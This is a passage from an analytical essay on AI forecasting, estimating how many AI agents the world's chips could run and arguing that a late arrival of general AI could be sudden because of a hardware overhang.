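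AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

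Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are likely to be exaggerated. But the two records are compatible. Three of the four misses were about the use of AI at work, while most of Todd's examples are about what AI can do in a test. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. People have underestimated how fast AI improves and sometimes overestimated how fast workplaces change. The survey's date of 2047 is therefore probably too late for a test of ability, while an early date for mass automation is more doubtful.

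Todd's record has its own bias because it covers a period when progress sped up, so anyone who extrapolated the earlier trend was bound to predict too little progress. If growth in compute slows after 2028, forecasters who have just learned to expect more could predict too much.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

Even if we knew when the first general AI would arrive, we would not know how much work it could do. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that if each copy needs a great deal of compute, the world would be virtually unchanged just after the invention. If each copy needs little, a hundred million of them, each as productive as an average American worker, would be like almost doubling the US workforce.

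Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 H100s, the size of xAI's first Colossus, could run a million. He estimated on the same basis that all the world's chips in spring 2026 could run about 100 million.

That capacity has been growing faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates for Epoch AI that the number of agents the world's AI chips could serve rose 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while peak computing power rose 2.6-fold. An agent on a long task keeps a lot of text in memory and adds to it a little at a time, so the size and speed of a chip's memory matter more than its peak computing power. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200,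 by Epoch AI's index.

The table starts from the million workers and compares that growth with a slower rate.

| | At 4.6-fold a year | At 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million | 1 million |
| After 1 year | 4.6 million | 2.5 million |
| After 2 years | 21 million | 6.3 million |
| After 3 years | 97 million | 16 million |

The true path will probably lie between the two columns. Nvidia's current generation of chips brought an unusually large gain over the previous one, and Epoch AI expects the next generation, Rubin, to bring a gain of only about 2.2-fold per chip. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 also delivered only about half of what the index predicted.

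Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, get larger totals by starting from memory, the scarcest component. They took the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are due to ship from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many GB300 chips it could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of a week and a person works about 40, so each agent puts in the hours of 4.2 people. Together, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the total would be equivalent to 8 billion full-time workers.

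These estimates are very rough. Epoch AI earlier estimated that a company like OpenAI would have about 7 million digital workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. The number also depends on how fast each agent has to run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that a system can serve more agents at once only by making each one slower, so its test counts them at fixed speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second.

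More importantly, the estimates measure hours of work but not its quality. A hundred million agents that each do a third of an accountant's tasks do not replace 33 million accountants, because somebody still has to do the other two thirds and check the results. There may also be too little demand. Li and Bye calculate that if companies used only a fifth of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices, they would have to sell between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion of AI work a year. If the recent trend continued, the leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

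The weaker form of the contrary view, that scarce chips will make the effects gradual, therefore depends on the first general AI being much more expensive to run than today's models. It may well be, since new abilities usually are. If each copy took 100 times the compute of a GPT-5-level worker, the world's chips in spring 2026 could have run only a million copies. But the cost of a given ability is falling 13-fold a year, so a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in under two years without any more spending. A labor ministry could make good use of that time, but most of the legal and institutional changes described earlier take longer.

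### Why a late arrival could be more sudden

A later general AI could arrive more suddenly than an earlier one, contrary to what people often assume, if the chips it needs are built before the method is found. A hardware overhang is a state in which enough chips for a much more capable AI already exist, so someone who finds a better method can use it at scale immediately.

Second Thoughts compares the present AI boom to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, there were already factories making graphics chips, huge amounts of digital text, and offices that did most of their work on computers. The world's supply of AI computing has since grown a thousandfold.

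Suppose that general AI needs one more idea, and that the number of copies depends only on the supply of chips. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, researchers who find the idea in 2035 can run about 1,500 times as many copies from the start as they could have in 2027. Even at 1.5-fold a year, they can run 26 times as many. The later discovery gives people eight more years to prepare, but far less time between the first copy and the hundred-millionth.

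A long delay makes the arrival of general AI more sudden only if the delay comes from a lack of ideas. If today's methods are inadequate and companies go on building data centers, more hardware will be available to run general AI when developers find better methods. If general AI is late because it needs more chips than anyone has, developers will reach it just as they get enough hardware, with little left over to run it widely. Someone who expects chips to postpone general AI can therefore consistently expect it to arrive gradually.

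The usual objection is that the chips will already be in use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and in spring 2026 companies were already rationing customers' use. Chips for a new model would have to come from existing users, many of whom have multi-year contracts.

That would slow the change, but busy chips can switch to a new job quickly. A company that already runs millions of agents can replace the model behind them with a better one overnight, and its customers would probably welcome it. Many of the other chips would switch because rental prices would rise. Todd notes that an H100 rented for around $2 an hour in spring 2026, and thinks the price could rise toward $50 if AI could do the work of a typical American office worker. Most existing uses of AI could not justify paying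 that much.

Physical limits are a better reason for doubt. A new method might need more memory than older chips have, and each company controls only part of the world's chip supply. The overhang would also be smaller if investors stopped paying for data centers during a long wait for the missing idea. A slowdown agreement could make it larger if it held back research but let companies keep installing chips for their customers, since those chips could then run whatever method researchers found after the agreement ended.
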